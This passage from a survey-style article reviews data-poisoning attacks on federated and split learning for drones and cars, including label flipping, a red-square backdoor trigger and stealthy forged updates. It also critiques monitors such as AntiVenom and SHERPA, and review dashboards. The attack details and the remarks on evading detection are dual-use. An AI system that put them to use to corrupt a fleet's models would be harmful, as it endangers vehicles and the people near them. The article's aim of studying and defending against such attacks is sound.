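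The result looks even stranger when compared with the earlier classifier. Blurring 10% of the images on all ten boards corrupts the same proportion of the training data as blurring 10% of a central collection, yet the federated model lost 27 points and the central one lost 9. Ottun notes that developers even blur some training images on purpose to make models more robust.

Ottun attributes the drop in accuracy to disturbed gradients. The gradients departed further from those of clean training as the poisoned share grew, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 across the network's layers. For three of the four attacks, however, accuracy hardly varied with the poisoned share, so this explanation does not account for most of the drop.

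Several other causes could have contributed. A run that progressed unsteadily might have met the stopping rule early and produced an undertrained model. The poisoning software might have resaved or resized every image on a board, including those it was meant to leave alone. If the experiment poisoned the boards one after another within a single training run, the ten-board results would also include damage from the earlier stages. Logs of how many rounds each run lasted would test the first possibility, and running all ten boards through the same procedure with the poisoned share set to zero would test the second.

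Boards that finish late or drop out are another possible cause. Sabo and colleagues measured the effect of dropouts without any poisoning, by disconnecting two of their ten Raspberry Pis in the fifth of ten training rounds and more in each of the next three. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 57.0% to 49.8% when the boards held similar data, and from 55.4% to 39.6% when the data was uneven.

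Accuracy also depends on which machines drop out. In another run, Sabo and colleagues removed the two boards that held most of the examples of certain classes. Final accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model took seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50%. An operator who sees accuracy fall should therefore check the list of connected devices before concluding that somebody has poisoned the data.

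Their second testbed used more powerful Nvidia Jetson boards. Its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points with similar data and 7.9 with uneven data. Before any attack, its accuracy was 73.4%, 16 points higher than on the Raspberry Pis. Sabo and colleagues attribute the difference to the faster hardware, but this testbed also had seven clients instead of ten, so each had more data. Such a large difference between two systems that had not been attacked is a reason to be cautious about attributing any single drop to poisoning.

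### The same boards under split learning

Ottun repeated the tests using split learning, with the laptop running the later layers. Without poisoning, accuracy was 71.8% with one board and the laptop, but only 53.7% with ten boards. Dividing the work among ten boards therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as a serious attack.

With all ten boards poisoned, accuracy fell to between 31% and 46%. Ottun concludes that poisoning hurt federated learning more. Accuracy fell by 22 to 37 points under federated learning and by 8 to 22 points under split learning, but the split model was less accurate before poisoning. It was also trained with one pass through the data per round instead of five, and with a different stopping rule.

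Split-learning accuracy rose under some attacks. It was 56.9% with data hidden in 5% of one board's images, and 55.5% with 15% of that board's labels flipped. Neither attack is likely to have helped the model, so differences of two or three points in these results are probably noise.

### Federated training for cars

*Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ben Chaabene, 2026) used three SunFounder PiCars, toy-sized cars with a camera and a Raspberry Pi. The roughly 40,000 training images came from the cars, a driving simulator and a public Audi dataset. The clean image classifier was right 94.2% of the time, and a separate navigation model completed 91.8% of its runs.

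One car then trained on flipped labels and took part in most rounds. Overall accuracy fell by 20%, and recall for the targeted class, the fraction of its images that the model recognised, fell by more than 25%. One car in three is a large share to compromise, and the attack did far more damage than compromising one board in ten did on Ottun's testbed. These figures measure image recognition errors and don't show how often a poisoned car would have crashed. Ben Chaabene's defence, which combines checks on each car, voting among the cars and a final check at the server, caught more than 90% of the poisoned updates.

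Garg and colleagues simulated a larger fleet of 40 cars, four of them malicious. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten cars, and every car received 60 new images because a real car might not have room to store old ones. The model predicted the path ahead as 17 points. In the label-flipping attack, the attackers multiplied the true path by −100, so a point 20 metres ahead of the car became a point 2 kilometres behind it.

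The poisoned labels raised the model's error score from 3.11 to 7.92 under plain averaging. Eight defences kept it between 3.04 and 4.02. A simple check that the path is physically possible would also catch such labels before training, without a human reviewer.

Garg and colleagues also designed a stealthier attack, FLStealth, in which the malicious cars forge updates that increase the error but stay close to those from honest cars. The error score rose into the hundreds of billions under plain averaging and into the millions under the trimmed mean. MultiKrum kept it to 4.69. The two defences that worked best, with scores of about 3.0 and 3.1, tested the clients' models on clean images held by the server.

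In Garg and colleagues' subtler backdoor attack, the malicious cars added a red square to 30% of their images and bent the end of the path to the right. Without a defence, the model's error score was 3.19 on ordinary images and 3.52 on images with the square. Garg and colleagues don't report how much the square raises a clean model's error, so some of that small difference may come from the square hiding part of the view.

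Clearer evidence came from a photograph of a person by a road in Singapore holding up a computer screen with the square on it. The model predicted a path to the right, although the road went left. When the researchers edited the person out, the predicted path was reasonable. This was a single scene, but it shows that a model poisoned through federated training can respond to a trigger in the real world.

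Garg and colleagues looked at the paths predicted under MultiKrum and found that the model still turned when the square was in the picture. The error scores with and without the square differed by only 0.06, which on its own would suggest that the defence had worked. Average error can hide a consistent swerve at the end of the path, which a person notices at once, provided they have pictures containing the trigger.

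In networks without a server, the effects of poisoned data spread from vehicle to vehicle. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that flipped labels at some vehicles caused errors in others several connections away. A technician who checked only the vehicle making mistakes might therefore miss the one with the flipped labels.

### Swarms that choose bad partners

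Poisoning can also affect decisions that don't use cameras. In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) simulated drones that form small groups to observe a point of interest. Adding a drone can lower a group's net benefit, so the swarm has to choose which drones to include. The researchers solved this problem for 10,000 random starting positions and trained a model to predict the best group from the drones' coordinates.

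The researchers then added false coordinates and poor groupings to the training data, of the kind an attacker might supply through a fake GPS app. With 40% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell from 91% to 63%, and the drones formed less efficient groups. A real swarm making such choices would waste energy, though nothing in this experiment would crash a drone. With 20% of the data poisoned, an analysis of which coordinates the model relied on found no significant change, so this kind of check might miss a moderate attack.

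*FedWGCA* (Fahim-Ul-Islam, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) studied models that monitor a drone's network traffic and sensor readings for intruders. Poisoning such a model could help an attacker carry out another attack unnoticed, such as the forced disconnections that Sabo and colleagues tested. The FedWGCA method discards updates of unusual size and gives smaller updates more weight. Its accuracy was about 92% with 10% of clients attacking and dropped considerably at 40%. Without an attack, the method scored 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for plain averaging, and was not significantly better than MultiKrum. An attacker could perhaps exploit the weighting by sending very small harmful updates, which the study did not test.

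### What a test bench can show about an aircraft

None of these experiments flew an aircraft running a poisoned model. Sabo and colleagues argue that small computers are a fair substitute for drones in their study because the wireless and login weaknesses they tested are the same whether or not the computer is in the air. The argument also applies to the arithmetic of federated averaging, since a Raspberry Pi on a desk computes the same update from the same images as one inside a drone. Testing on a Raspberry Pi can also reveal practical problems, such as heat or slow training, that a simulation on one large computer would miss.

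The argument doesn't cover the images or what happens after a prediction. Ottun's boards were in a room at 23°C, connected by cable, and held a random mixture of photographs. A drone films long sequences of nearly identical frames from one place, in one kind of weather. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their random division of the images was unrealistic for the same reason. In a real fleet, the data would be divided less evenly.

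Accuracy on single photographs is also a poor guide to the danger in flight, because a drone approaching an obstacle gets many chances to recognise it. If a model classifies 70% of frames correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine frames will be correct 90% of the time. Neighbouring frames tend to produce the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. A backdoor can defeat this protection because the trigger may be visible in every frame.

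The harm from a loss of accuracy also depends on the task. A drone that mistakes glass for plastic sorts some rubbish wrongly. A similar loss in a model that recognises pedestrians might injure someone, or might do no harm if the drone also has a distance sensor that stops it. Recognising traffic signs is closer to a safety task, but it is a task for road vehicles, and after a sign is mislabelled, the vehicle's software still has to decide whether to brake.

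Researchers could gather much of the missing evidence at little risk by using a ground robot. They could smear its lens, let it collect and label images as usual, and train a fleet's model on those images. They could then clean the lens and compare the robot's driving with that of an identical robot whose model was trained without those images.

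## Flagging poisoned devices from their processor activity

An operator who uses secure aggregation cannot see any individual drone's update. Ottun designed a monitor called AntiVenom for this situation. It records how hard each device's processor works during training and flags devices with abnormal activity so a person can check them. It does not need the training images or the model.

Such a monitor would also be useful in split learning, where the server receives intermediate values instead of a complete update. Xie and Lyu (2025), in *HealSplit*, explain that this makes defences adapted from federated learning less effective in a hybrid of federated and split learning. Abera, Knauer and Sadeghi (2025), in *SafeSplit*, consider existing federated defences inapplicable to split learning. Ottun tested AntiVenom under both federated and split learning on the ten Raspberry Pis. Kuchida's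 master's thesis from the same university, *Edge Intelligence on Command* (2025), describes the same experiments and adds details that help in judging them.

### From a thermal camera to built-in readings

Both theses trace the idea to *ThermWare* (Garg, Shahid and colleagues, 2023), which used a thermal camera to detect malware, though the theses present it as a way of detecting poisoned training data. The camera filmed a small circuit board to pick up the heat that its storage chip gives off when a program writes a file, as malware often does. A $500 camera detected writes of at least 400 kilobytes with 80% accuracy, and a $10,000 camera exceeded 90%. The method missed some network scans, which need little processing, and malware could also evade it by pausing to let the chips cool.

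To find out whether poisoned data also makes a device run hotter, the Tartu researchers trained a traffic-sign classifier on one Raspberry Pi. They covered part of the image or changed the label in 5% to 20% of the examples and filmed the board with a thermal camera. With 20% of the images partly covered, the board ran 5.3°C hotter on average than with clean data. Poisoning also lengthened training by 18% to 22%, depending on the attack. Filming every drone in a fleet with a thermal camera is impractical, so AntiVenom uses readings the device already collects, such as processor load, memory use and temperature.

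Ottun explains the heat by saying that poisoned examples produce larger gradients, which require larger updates and therefore heavier processing. It is doubtful that larger updates require heavier processing, because a training pass through a given network takes about the same number of calculations whatever the image shows, and a processor adds 0.4 to a parameter as quickly as it adds 0.001. Changing a label doesn't alter the image at all. A simpler explanation is that the model learned more slowly from poisoned data, so it trained for longer and the processor got hotter.

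On the ten-board testbed, heavy poisoning shortened training instead. Kuchida reports that clean runs typically converged within 40 rounds, while federated runs with 30% of the data poisoned on all ten boards stopped at about round 7. Training stopped after five rounds without improvement, so the poisoned models had stopped improving by about round 2. This supports the suspicion that some of the accuracy lost to poisoning is due to undertraining. A monitor could also be responding to the length of a run rather than to the poison itself.

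AntiVenom depends on Ottun's assumption that the attacker corrupts only the data and can't falsify the processor readings. Ottun acknowledges that the trusted hardware that could enforce this currently handles large volumes of data poorly. The readings can also reveal what a device's user is doing, as Kuchida notes, so sending them to a server gives up some privacy. AntiVenom can avoid this by analysing them on the device.

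### How AntiVenom scores a device

AntiVenom first records the readings at regular intervals while the device trains. Kuchida cut the recordings to cover only local training, leaving out the time when the server combined the updates.

It then looks for change points, the moments when a reading shifts to a new level. For this it uses an algorithm called Pruned Exact Linear Time (PELT), which divides the recording into segments so as to minimise

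$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}} (x_t - \bar{x}_{\text{segment}})^2 + \beta K$$

Here $x_t$ is the reading at time $t$, $\bar{x}_{\text{segment}}$ is the average reading in its segment, $K$ is the number of change points and $\beta$ is the penalty for each one. Suppose six readings of processor load are 30, 31, 30, 70, 71 and 69, and the penalty is 10. Treating them as one segment gives a total of about 2,363. Dividing them after the third reading gives 2.7 plus the penalty, or 12.7. A further division would add 10 and subtract less than 3, so PELT, which seeks the lowest total, reports one change point. The number of change points depends heavily on the penalty, and neither thesis gives the value used.

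AntiVenom next calculates three quantities. The change point index (CPI) is the number of change points divided by the duration $T$ of the recording:

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CP}(t)$$

where $\text{CP}(t)$ is 1 at a change point and 0 elsewhere. If time is in seconds, a CPI of 0.05 means one change every 20 seconds. The threshold compares the device's CPI when idle with its CPI when training on clean data:

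$$\text{DCPI}_{\text{thresh}} = |\text{CPI}_{\text{idle}} - \text{CPI}_{\text{clean}}|$$

On the testbed, the researchers measured the idle value over one hour and the clean value over ten training rounds. During later training, device $k$ receives the score

$$\text{DCPI}_k = |\text{CPI}_k - \text{DCPI}_{\text{thresh}}|$$

which Ottun calls the device change point index. If the score exceeds the threshold, AntiVenom passes the device to a classifier, a small machine-learning model trained on examples from devices known to be clean or poisoned.

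### The printed rule can flag clean devices

A device that behaves exactly as it did in its clean test should never exceed the threshold. The table applies the rule to three such devices, with invented numbers.

| Clean device | Idle CPI | Clean training CPI | Threshold | DCPI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet when idle | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Busier when idle | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Flagged |
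| Quiet device with extra background work | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Flagged |

If training causes more changes than idling, subtracting the threshold from a clean device's CPI leaves its idle CPI. The device therefore passes only if its clean training CPI is at least twice its idle CPI.

The last device in the table is the same as the first, but with 0.02 of background activity added in both states. Taking the difference between idle and clean values cancels this activity in the threshold, but the device's own CPI and score still include it. Ottun and Kuchida both write that taking the difference cancels the effect of other software, which is true only of the threshold.

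The rule also misses devices whose CPI becomes unusually low, because a score can exceed the threshold only when the device's CPI is more than twice the threshold. Comparing each device's CPI with its own clean value would avoid all these problems. The accuracy figures in the two theses come from the classifiers, so they don't show how often the printed rule would be right.

### Accuracy on the testbed

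Kuchida treated each training round on each device as one example, labelled clean or poisoned. About 120,000 examples came from federated learning and 40,000 from split learning. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the two.

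| Information given to the classifier | Federated, litter | Split, litter | Split, traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCPI | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| DCPI and global accuracy | 74% | 69% | 68% |
| DCPI and CPI | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| DCPI, CPI and global accuracy | 80% | 74% | 76% |
| DCPI, CPI, global accuracy and loss | 80% | 72% | 75% |

The best result was 87%, from a random forest that received all four kinds of information in federated learning. But a monitor without access to the server wouldn't have the global model's accuracy or loss (the model's error during training), so 76% is the fairer figure for AntiVenom in federated learning.

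The traffic-sign test used a different network, pretrained on other images. The researchers seem to have trained new classifiers for this test, so it shows that the procedure can work on a second task, but not that a classifier trained on one task would work on another.

Kuchida tried a third classifier on the traffic signs, a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between poisoned and clean devices. It reached only 52% with DCPI alone. If poisoned devices simply had higher scores, it should have done about as well as the other two. The random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier may instead have learned which ranges of scores were common in particular training sessions.

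### How the test design could raise the scores

If the four settings, with one, four, seven and ten poisoned boards, each supplied the same number of examples, 22 of every 40 examples were poisoned, and a classifier that labelled every example "poisoned" would be right 55% of the time. A classifier given only the number of poisoned boards in each session could do much better by using the more common label for that session.

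| Poisoned boards out of ten | Correct if the answer is always "poisoned" | Correct with the commoner answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total out of 40 | 22 (55%) | 32 (80%) |

A classifier could therefore reach 80% without being able to tell a poisoned board from a clean one in the same session. It could infer the number of poisoned boards from the global model's accuracy, which fell as that number rose. A random split would also put boards from the same round in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could recognise the round by its global accuracy and loss, which are the same for every board in it.

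This can't explain the results from DCPI alone, but similar problems might. Neither thesis reports keeping sessions or devices separate when splitting the data. Neighbouring rounds on one board are likely to look alike because they share the same cooling and background software. If the researchers always poisoned the boards in numerical order, as their one detailed example suggests, a classifier that only recognised the board would be right 70% of the time. A fairer test would train the classifier on some boards and sessions and test it on others. It should also leave out one kind of attack during training, because a real attacker may use a kind the classifier has never seen.

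The two theses also leave some doubt about the classifier's inputs. Ottun writes that the researchers combined the readings with device identities, the poisoning method, the poisoned share, and global accuracy and loss. The poisoned share alone would be enough to identify a poisoned device, because it is zero on a clean one. The modest results suggest that the share wasn't an input, and Kuchida lists only DCPI, CPI, accuracy and loss. Publishing the data and code would settle the question.

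Kuchida says in the description of the method that results will be reported as F1 scores, but labels them as accuracy in the results table. F1 combines precision with the fraction of poisoned examples found. If the figures are F1 scores, the 76% is less impressive, because labelling every example "poisoned" would score 71%.

### Clean and poisoned boards overlap

In one federated trial, the researchers blurred 30% of the images on seven boards and left three boards clean. Kuchida reports that the poisoned boards' average DCPI over 20 rounds was no higher than the clean boards'. The poisoned boards' scores varied slightly more, with a standard deviation of about 0.0067 compared with 0.0063. A reviewer could hardly identify a poisoned board from so small a difference.

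Both theses report a statistically significant difference between the groups, citing a Mann–Whitney test result of 12,532. This test compares every value in one group with every value in the other, and its result can't exceed the number of pairs. Over 20 rounds, seven boards in one group and three in the other give 140 and 60 values, or 8,400 pairs. Either the test used more data than the description suggests or the reported result is wrong.

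Across all the federated sessions, average DCPI rose with the poisoned share. The correlation was 0.92 for hidden data, 0.84 for blurring and for covering, and 0.76 for label flipping. Hidden data gave the strongest result, which is odd because it changes the images least. The hidden data was a short message written into the lowest bit of the colour values, which shifts a value by at most one step out of 255.

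The way the software saved the images might explain this. A message in the lowest bits doesn't normally survive JPEG compression, so the altered images probably needed a lossless format. Lossless files are usually larger and could change how the board loads its data. Saving clean images with the same software, without hiding a message in them, would show whether AntiVenom responds to the file format.

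In split learning, the Mann–Whitney result was zero, which means the ranges of poisoned and clean values did not overlap. But the classifiers were wrong about a fifth of the time on single rounds, so the test presumably compared averages. Averages over many rounds may be more reliable than single scores, though a reviewer would have to wait longer for a flag. In the trial with seven blurred boards, even averaging over 20 rounds didn't help.

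### Background work and changing conditions

A real drone also runs navigation, radio and camera software while it trains. To imitate this, the researchers ran 4, 8 or 12 extra processes on selected boards, each using about a tenth of one processor core. Training alone used about 70% of the processor, and the 12 processes took up most of the rest. Poisoned and clean boards still differed significantly at each level, although the results for label flipping were inconsistent.

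These processes probably create a fairly steady processor load. AntiVenom counts changes in load, so software that starts and stops could cause more errors. A drone might, for example, begin mapping when it reaches a new street, or send a batch of video when it regains a connection. Ottun acknowledges that scheduled jobs and failing hardware can look like attacks, and recommends AntiVenom for devices with a single, steady task and for periods of low activity.

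The researchers used processor temperature as a signal, so they kept the room at a steady temperature. In flight, sunshine and moving air would also affect how hot the processor gets. Ottun showed that two models of Raspberry Pi respond differently to the same load and designed DCPI to allow for such differences, but all ten boards on the testbed were the same model.

Like GShield, AntiVenom has to start with no poisoning present, because it treats the activity in its baseline as normal. A software update or a new network could make the baseline outdated. Ottun also notes that an attacker might add poison gradually to avoid detection, and suggests monitoring changes in the data as well. None of the four attacks was a backdoor, and backdoors may disturb training much less.

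### Few poisoned drones, many false flags

AntiVenom is meant to support human oversight, but no reviewer took part in the experiments, which didn't measure whether a flag helped anyone find poisoned data or how long a check would take. DCPI doesn't show a reviewer which images to look at or whether an attacker, a dirty lens or a failing fan caused the flag.

The number of flags would depend mainly on how many drones were poisoned. Write $p$ for the fraction of the fleet that is poisoned, $d$ for the fraction of poisoned drones that the monitor flags, and $e$ for the fraction of clean drones that it flags by mistake. Then

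$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + e\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose that a monitor is right about 80% of poisoned drones and 80% of clean ones, and that the fleet has 1,000 drones.

| Poisoned drones | True flags | False flags | Missed drones | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 2 | 4% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 63% |
| 550 | 440 | 90 | 110 | 83% |

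The last row has the same proportion of poisoned devices as the testbed experiments. With only ten poisoned drones, the same monitor produces about 25 false flags for every true one. Checking all 206 flags at ten minutes each would take 34 hours, and reviewers might stop taking them seriously. The classifiers judged single rounds, so a similar number of flags could arrive in every round. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only eight of the 990 clean drones, or 0.8%.

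Even the 20% error rate for clean drones is an assumption, because neither thesis reports false flags and missed devices separately. An accuracy of 80% means eight errors in 40 examples. If all eight were false flags, the monitor would wrongly flag 44% of clean devices. If all eight were misses, it would overlook 36% of poisoned devices and raise no false alarms. An operator would need to know the actual mix of errors before deciding how many reviewers to employ.

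### What a second check would add

An operator could reduce false flags by having people review only drones that fail two different checks. Suppose the second check is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's. With ten poisoned drones among 1,000, both checks would flag about 6.4 poisoned drones and 39.6 clean ones. Precision would rise from 4% to 14%, but the number of poisoned drones missed would also rise, from two to 3.6. With 300 poisoned drones, precision would rise from 63% to 87%.

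However, two checks on the same hardware are unlikely to be independent, because a background job can raise processor load, power use and temperature at once. In the thermal-camera study by Garg and colleagues, heat and power readings had a correlation of 0.76 while malware was running. If the errors of two drone monitors were that strongly correlated, both would flag the same 160 or so of the 990 clean drones, and precision would be only 4.5%.

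Checking the images would probably provide more new information than a second hardware reading, because an automatic test for blur, for example, wouldn't react to a failing fan. But the image check might not be fully independent of the processor check, because fog could blur the images and also disturb training. An operator could measure the overlap by running both checks on drones that technicians have just inspected and counting how often they flag the same clean drones.

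### Following each client's learning

*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) presents attestedFL, a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence. It keeps a history of each client's updates and checks whether the client seems to be learning. It is designed to detect attackers who forge updates to stop the global model from improving. These attackers don't need to train, so their updates may show no steady progress.

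After a warm-up period, a client must pass three tests to stay in the average. Its model must move closer to the global model fast enough. Its successive models must become more alike, which the server judges from their output-layer parameters. Its error on a small set of examples held by the server must not keep rising. The similarity and error tests compare a client with its own past, so an honest client with unusual data has a better chance of passing than under a rule that compares clients with one another. The method also doesn't require the operator to guess the number of attackers.

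As with AntiVenom, one of the printed rules is unclear. According to the text, the server excludes clients below a certain limit in the speed test, but under the formula it accepts only those clients.

In one simulation, ten clients held the trip records of ten travellers in Montréal, and the model learned to recognise their means of transport. One or two clients began sending forged updates after round 30, 130 or 190. The speed test raised the attacked model's accuracy by an average of 41%, and the similarity test raised it by 45%. The dataset had only 321 trip segments for training and 87 for testing.

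AntiVenom and attestedFL are suited to different attackers. attestedFL may miss a drone that trains normally on mislabelled images, because the drone can make steady progress towards the wrong model. Al Mallah and colleagues note that attackers who plant backdoors also train towards a consistent goal. AntiVenom is meant to catch poisoned data, but it assumes that attackers do not forge updates. Requiring both monitors to flag a drone would therefore miss many attackers of either kind.

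The operator could instead investigate every drone that either monitor flags. If each monitor independently flagged 20% of clean drones by mistake, reviewers would have about 356 false flags to check among 990 clean drones, compared with 198 from one monitor alone. The operator would also have to give up ordinary secure aggregation, because attestedFL requires access to each client's update.

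## Tools that help a reviewer inspect clients and undo damage

A monitor such as AntiVenom flags a drone without showing why. To find the reason, a reviewer can examine the drone's images, the model trained on them, or how the drone differs from the rest of the fleet. If the drone is poisoned, the operator also has to remove its effect from the global model.

### How explanation methods work

Explanation methods estimate which parts of an input led a model to its answer. Some common ones hide parts of a picture and measure how the model's confidence changes. To make an occlusion map, a program slides a blank patch across the picture and records how far confidence falls at each position. LIME divides the picture into irregular regions, hides many combinations of them, and fits a simple formula that gives each region a weight.

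SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. If $F$ is the set of features and $f(S)$ is the model's confidence when it sees only the features in $S$, feature $l$ receives

$$\phi_l = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{l\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{l\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

Suppose a network's confidence that a picture shows plastic is 20% when the picture is blank, 50% when only a bottle's cap is visible, 40% when only the label is visible and 90% when both are. The cap adds 30 points on its own and 50 when the label is already visible, so its SHAP value is the average, 40 points. The label's is 30, and the two add up to the full rise of 70 points. Twenty features have about a million combinations, so software usually estimates SHAP values instead of calculating them exactly.

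If a model's answer depended on a smudge in the corner of one picture, a reviewer would have reason to look for the same smudge in others.

### The test on poisoned litter photographs

Ottun applied all three methods to the litter classifier, using ten images from each of the six categories. The researchers blurred images or hid data in them, cut each object out of its background, and measured the share of pixels each method marked as important. They then calculated the coefficient of variation of those shares (their standard deviation divided by their average).

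| Method | Blurring | Hidden data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion map | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Ottun treats a higher coefficient as evidence that a method identifies poisoned data better, which would put LIME and occlusion maps ahead of SHAP. But the coefficient only measures how much the marked area varies between pictures, and it could be just as high for clean photographs of differently shaped bottles. Measuring detection would have required counting how often each method distinguished a poisoned image from a clean one. Ottun also states that the coefficients were larger for hidden data, but the averages in the thesis are larger for blurring with every method.

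Paper and cardboard, which have regular shapes, were the easiest categories to explain. Results varied most for metal, plastic and general rubbish. The poisoning seemed to affect backgrounds more than objects, so separating the two might help.

Ottun concludes that explanation methods need prior knowledge of possible attacks and may not reveal the cause of a problem. The computing needed to separate and analyse the objects also drains a drone's resources faster. The thesis presents AntiVenom as a faster alternative.

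### Explaining a whole model

A reviewer can also compare a model's explanations before and after suspected poisoning. Ottun's thesis describes SPATIAL, a dashboard that supports this comparison and can display two versions of a model side by side. The user uploads a model and dataset, and the dashboard offers all three explanation methods along with measures of fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. A language model rewords the results to suit the user's expertise.

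In one trial of SPATIAL, the researchers flipped labels in motion-sensor data used to detect falls among elderly people. The average accuracy of five models dropped from 90% to 75% as the share of poisoned data rose to 50%. For each fall in a clean test set, they found the five most similar falls and measured how far apart the SHAP explanations were. The distance was greater when more of the data was poisoned, so it could serve as a warning sign. In a second trial, on network traffic, SHAP showed that the model had begun to rely on different features after an attack, but Ottun notes that this alone was not enough to identify the cause.

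Asadi and colleagues used SHAP in a similar way on their simulated drone swarm, comparing a poisoned model with a clean one on 100 test cases. The differences were significant with 30% and 40% of the data poisoned but not with 20%, though they conclude that inefficient groupings become identifiable above 10%. An operator would need a saved model known to be clean for this comparison. Honest training in a new area might also change which features matter, and they didn't measure how much.

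### Explanations as a filter for clients

*SHERPA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP in an automatic defence that can also show a person why a client was excluded. The server runs every client's model on the same reference image and calculates a SHAP map for each possible answer, so each client gets ten maps if the task is to recognise handwritten digits. A clustering program then groups similar maps. Honest clients' maps for "3" should fall into one group, while those of a client trained on random labels end up elsewhere, mixed with its maps for other digits. A client gets a point for each of its maps in a mixed group. The server excludes clients whose score reaches the average and gives the others less weight the more points they have.

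In the main test, ten of 20 clients trained on random labels. All the figures are percentages.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with SHERPA | Compromised clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 87.5 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 90 | 0 |
| Clothing | 71.4 | 66.6 | 70.8 | 92 | 6 |
| Network traffic (NSL-KDD) | 95.7 | 93.8 | 95.3 | 98 | 24 |
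| 5G network traffic | 99.4 | 92.6 | 98.9 | 86 | 16 |

Excluding a quarter of the honest clients barely affected accuracy on the NSL-KDD data. Excluding honest clients could reduce accuracy more in a fleet where one drone holds all the footage of some rare object.

SHERPA doesn't need an honest majority. In a test on digits with 80% of clients compromised, it caught all of them but also flagged 10% of the honest ones. The calculation took about half a second with one reference image and five seconds with ten. One image was too few for a task with only two possible answers, sorting faces into male and female. On that task, SHERPA classified 56% of clients correctly with one image and 94% with five.

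The printed rule has two problems. At least one client's score always reaches the average, so the server would exclude someone in every round, even without an attack. The rule also fails on an attack that Sandeepa and colleagues illustrate, in which three of ten clients swap the labels of 1s and 7s. Those clients' maps for "1" land among the honest maps for "7", and vice versa. A person looking at the plot can see which three clients are out of place, but the rule gives a point to everyone in a mixed group, so honest and compromised clients end up with equal scores. A majority vote within each group would fix this as long as most clients were honest.

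SHERPA analyses each client's model separately, so it can't run under ordinary secure aggregation. The explanations are sensitive too. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can use shared SHAP values to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *RAB2-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2026) proposes a newer explainable defence that also aims to treat "poor" clients fairly.

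### Visual tools for comparing clients

FATEBoard, a dashboard for WeBank's FATE platform, displays training logs, performance and results. According to *VFLens* (2022), FATEBoard doesn't let users inspect samples in detail. Researchers have built several tools that do more.

*VADAF* (Meng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for a reviewer at the server. Its main screen shows the distribution of the clients' accuracy and error in each round. Selecting a client opens a map with the global model in the centre and each client's model as a dot, so unusual models appear near the edge. Other views chart the client's history, mark the parameters that differ most from the global model's, and list the classes that the client's model confuses.

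Meng and colleagues used the tool to find a client that had trained for many rounds without improving much, though its model performed much better than the attackers' models. Because this was a simulation, they could open the client's training images and confirm that the cause was skewed or incomplete digits.

The program that marks suspicious dots found every client that reversed its updates or added moderate random noise. It missed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, but noise that small did no obvious harm to the model. It also missed clients that flipped only a few labels, which is more worrying because such attacks can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. VADAF works only without encryption, and it stores every client's model in a central database, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy risk.

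*HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) puts the reviewer at a client instead. The client trains a second model only on its own data, and the tool groups the examples on which that model and the global model disagree. The tool doesn't need other clients' updates, so it should work under secure aggregation, and the reviewer is entitled to see the examples.

Wang and colleagues built HetVis to study uneven data, but it also exposed bad labels. In a task about face masks, the two models disagreed on 547 pictures. One group of these contained seven pictures of a person holding a banana over their mouth, wrongly labelled as wearing a mask. The global model correctly predicted "no mask" at round 90, but by round 200 it had learned the wrong answer for at least one of them. A reviewer who checked at round 90 could have corrected the labels before then. The method depends on the client's owner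 wanting to find the mistake, so it wouldn't expose an attacker who poisons their own data.

Zhang's *FedCare* describes a tool that works during training, tries to distinguish attacks from non-malicious failures, and recommends a defence. The table shows how much people took part in testing these systems.

| Tool | People who tried it | What the researchers collected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VADAF | A professor and two doctoral students | Interview comments |
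| HetVis | Three federated-learning researchers, about an hour each | Interview comments |
| FedCare | Expert interview | Comments, alongside case studies and a quantitative experiment |
| SPATIAL | None reported; software imitated up to 100 users | Response times |
| SHERPA | None reported | The algorithm's detection rates |
| SHAP diagnosis of swarms | None reported | Statistical differences between models |

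Specialists who tried VADAF and HetVis on prepared examples liked the tools. Neither study measured how many compromised clients the specialists found or how many honest ones they wrongly flagged.

Load tests of SPATIAL show when a reviewer would have to wait. With 100 simulated users, SHAP and LIME explanations of numerical data took about a quarter of a second, but some charts took 17 seconds. LIME explanations of images took more than a second even with far fewer simultaneous requests.

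### Looking at synthetic examples

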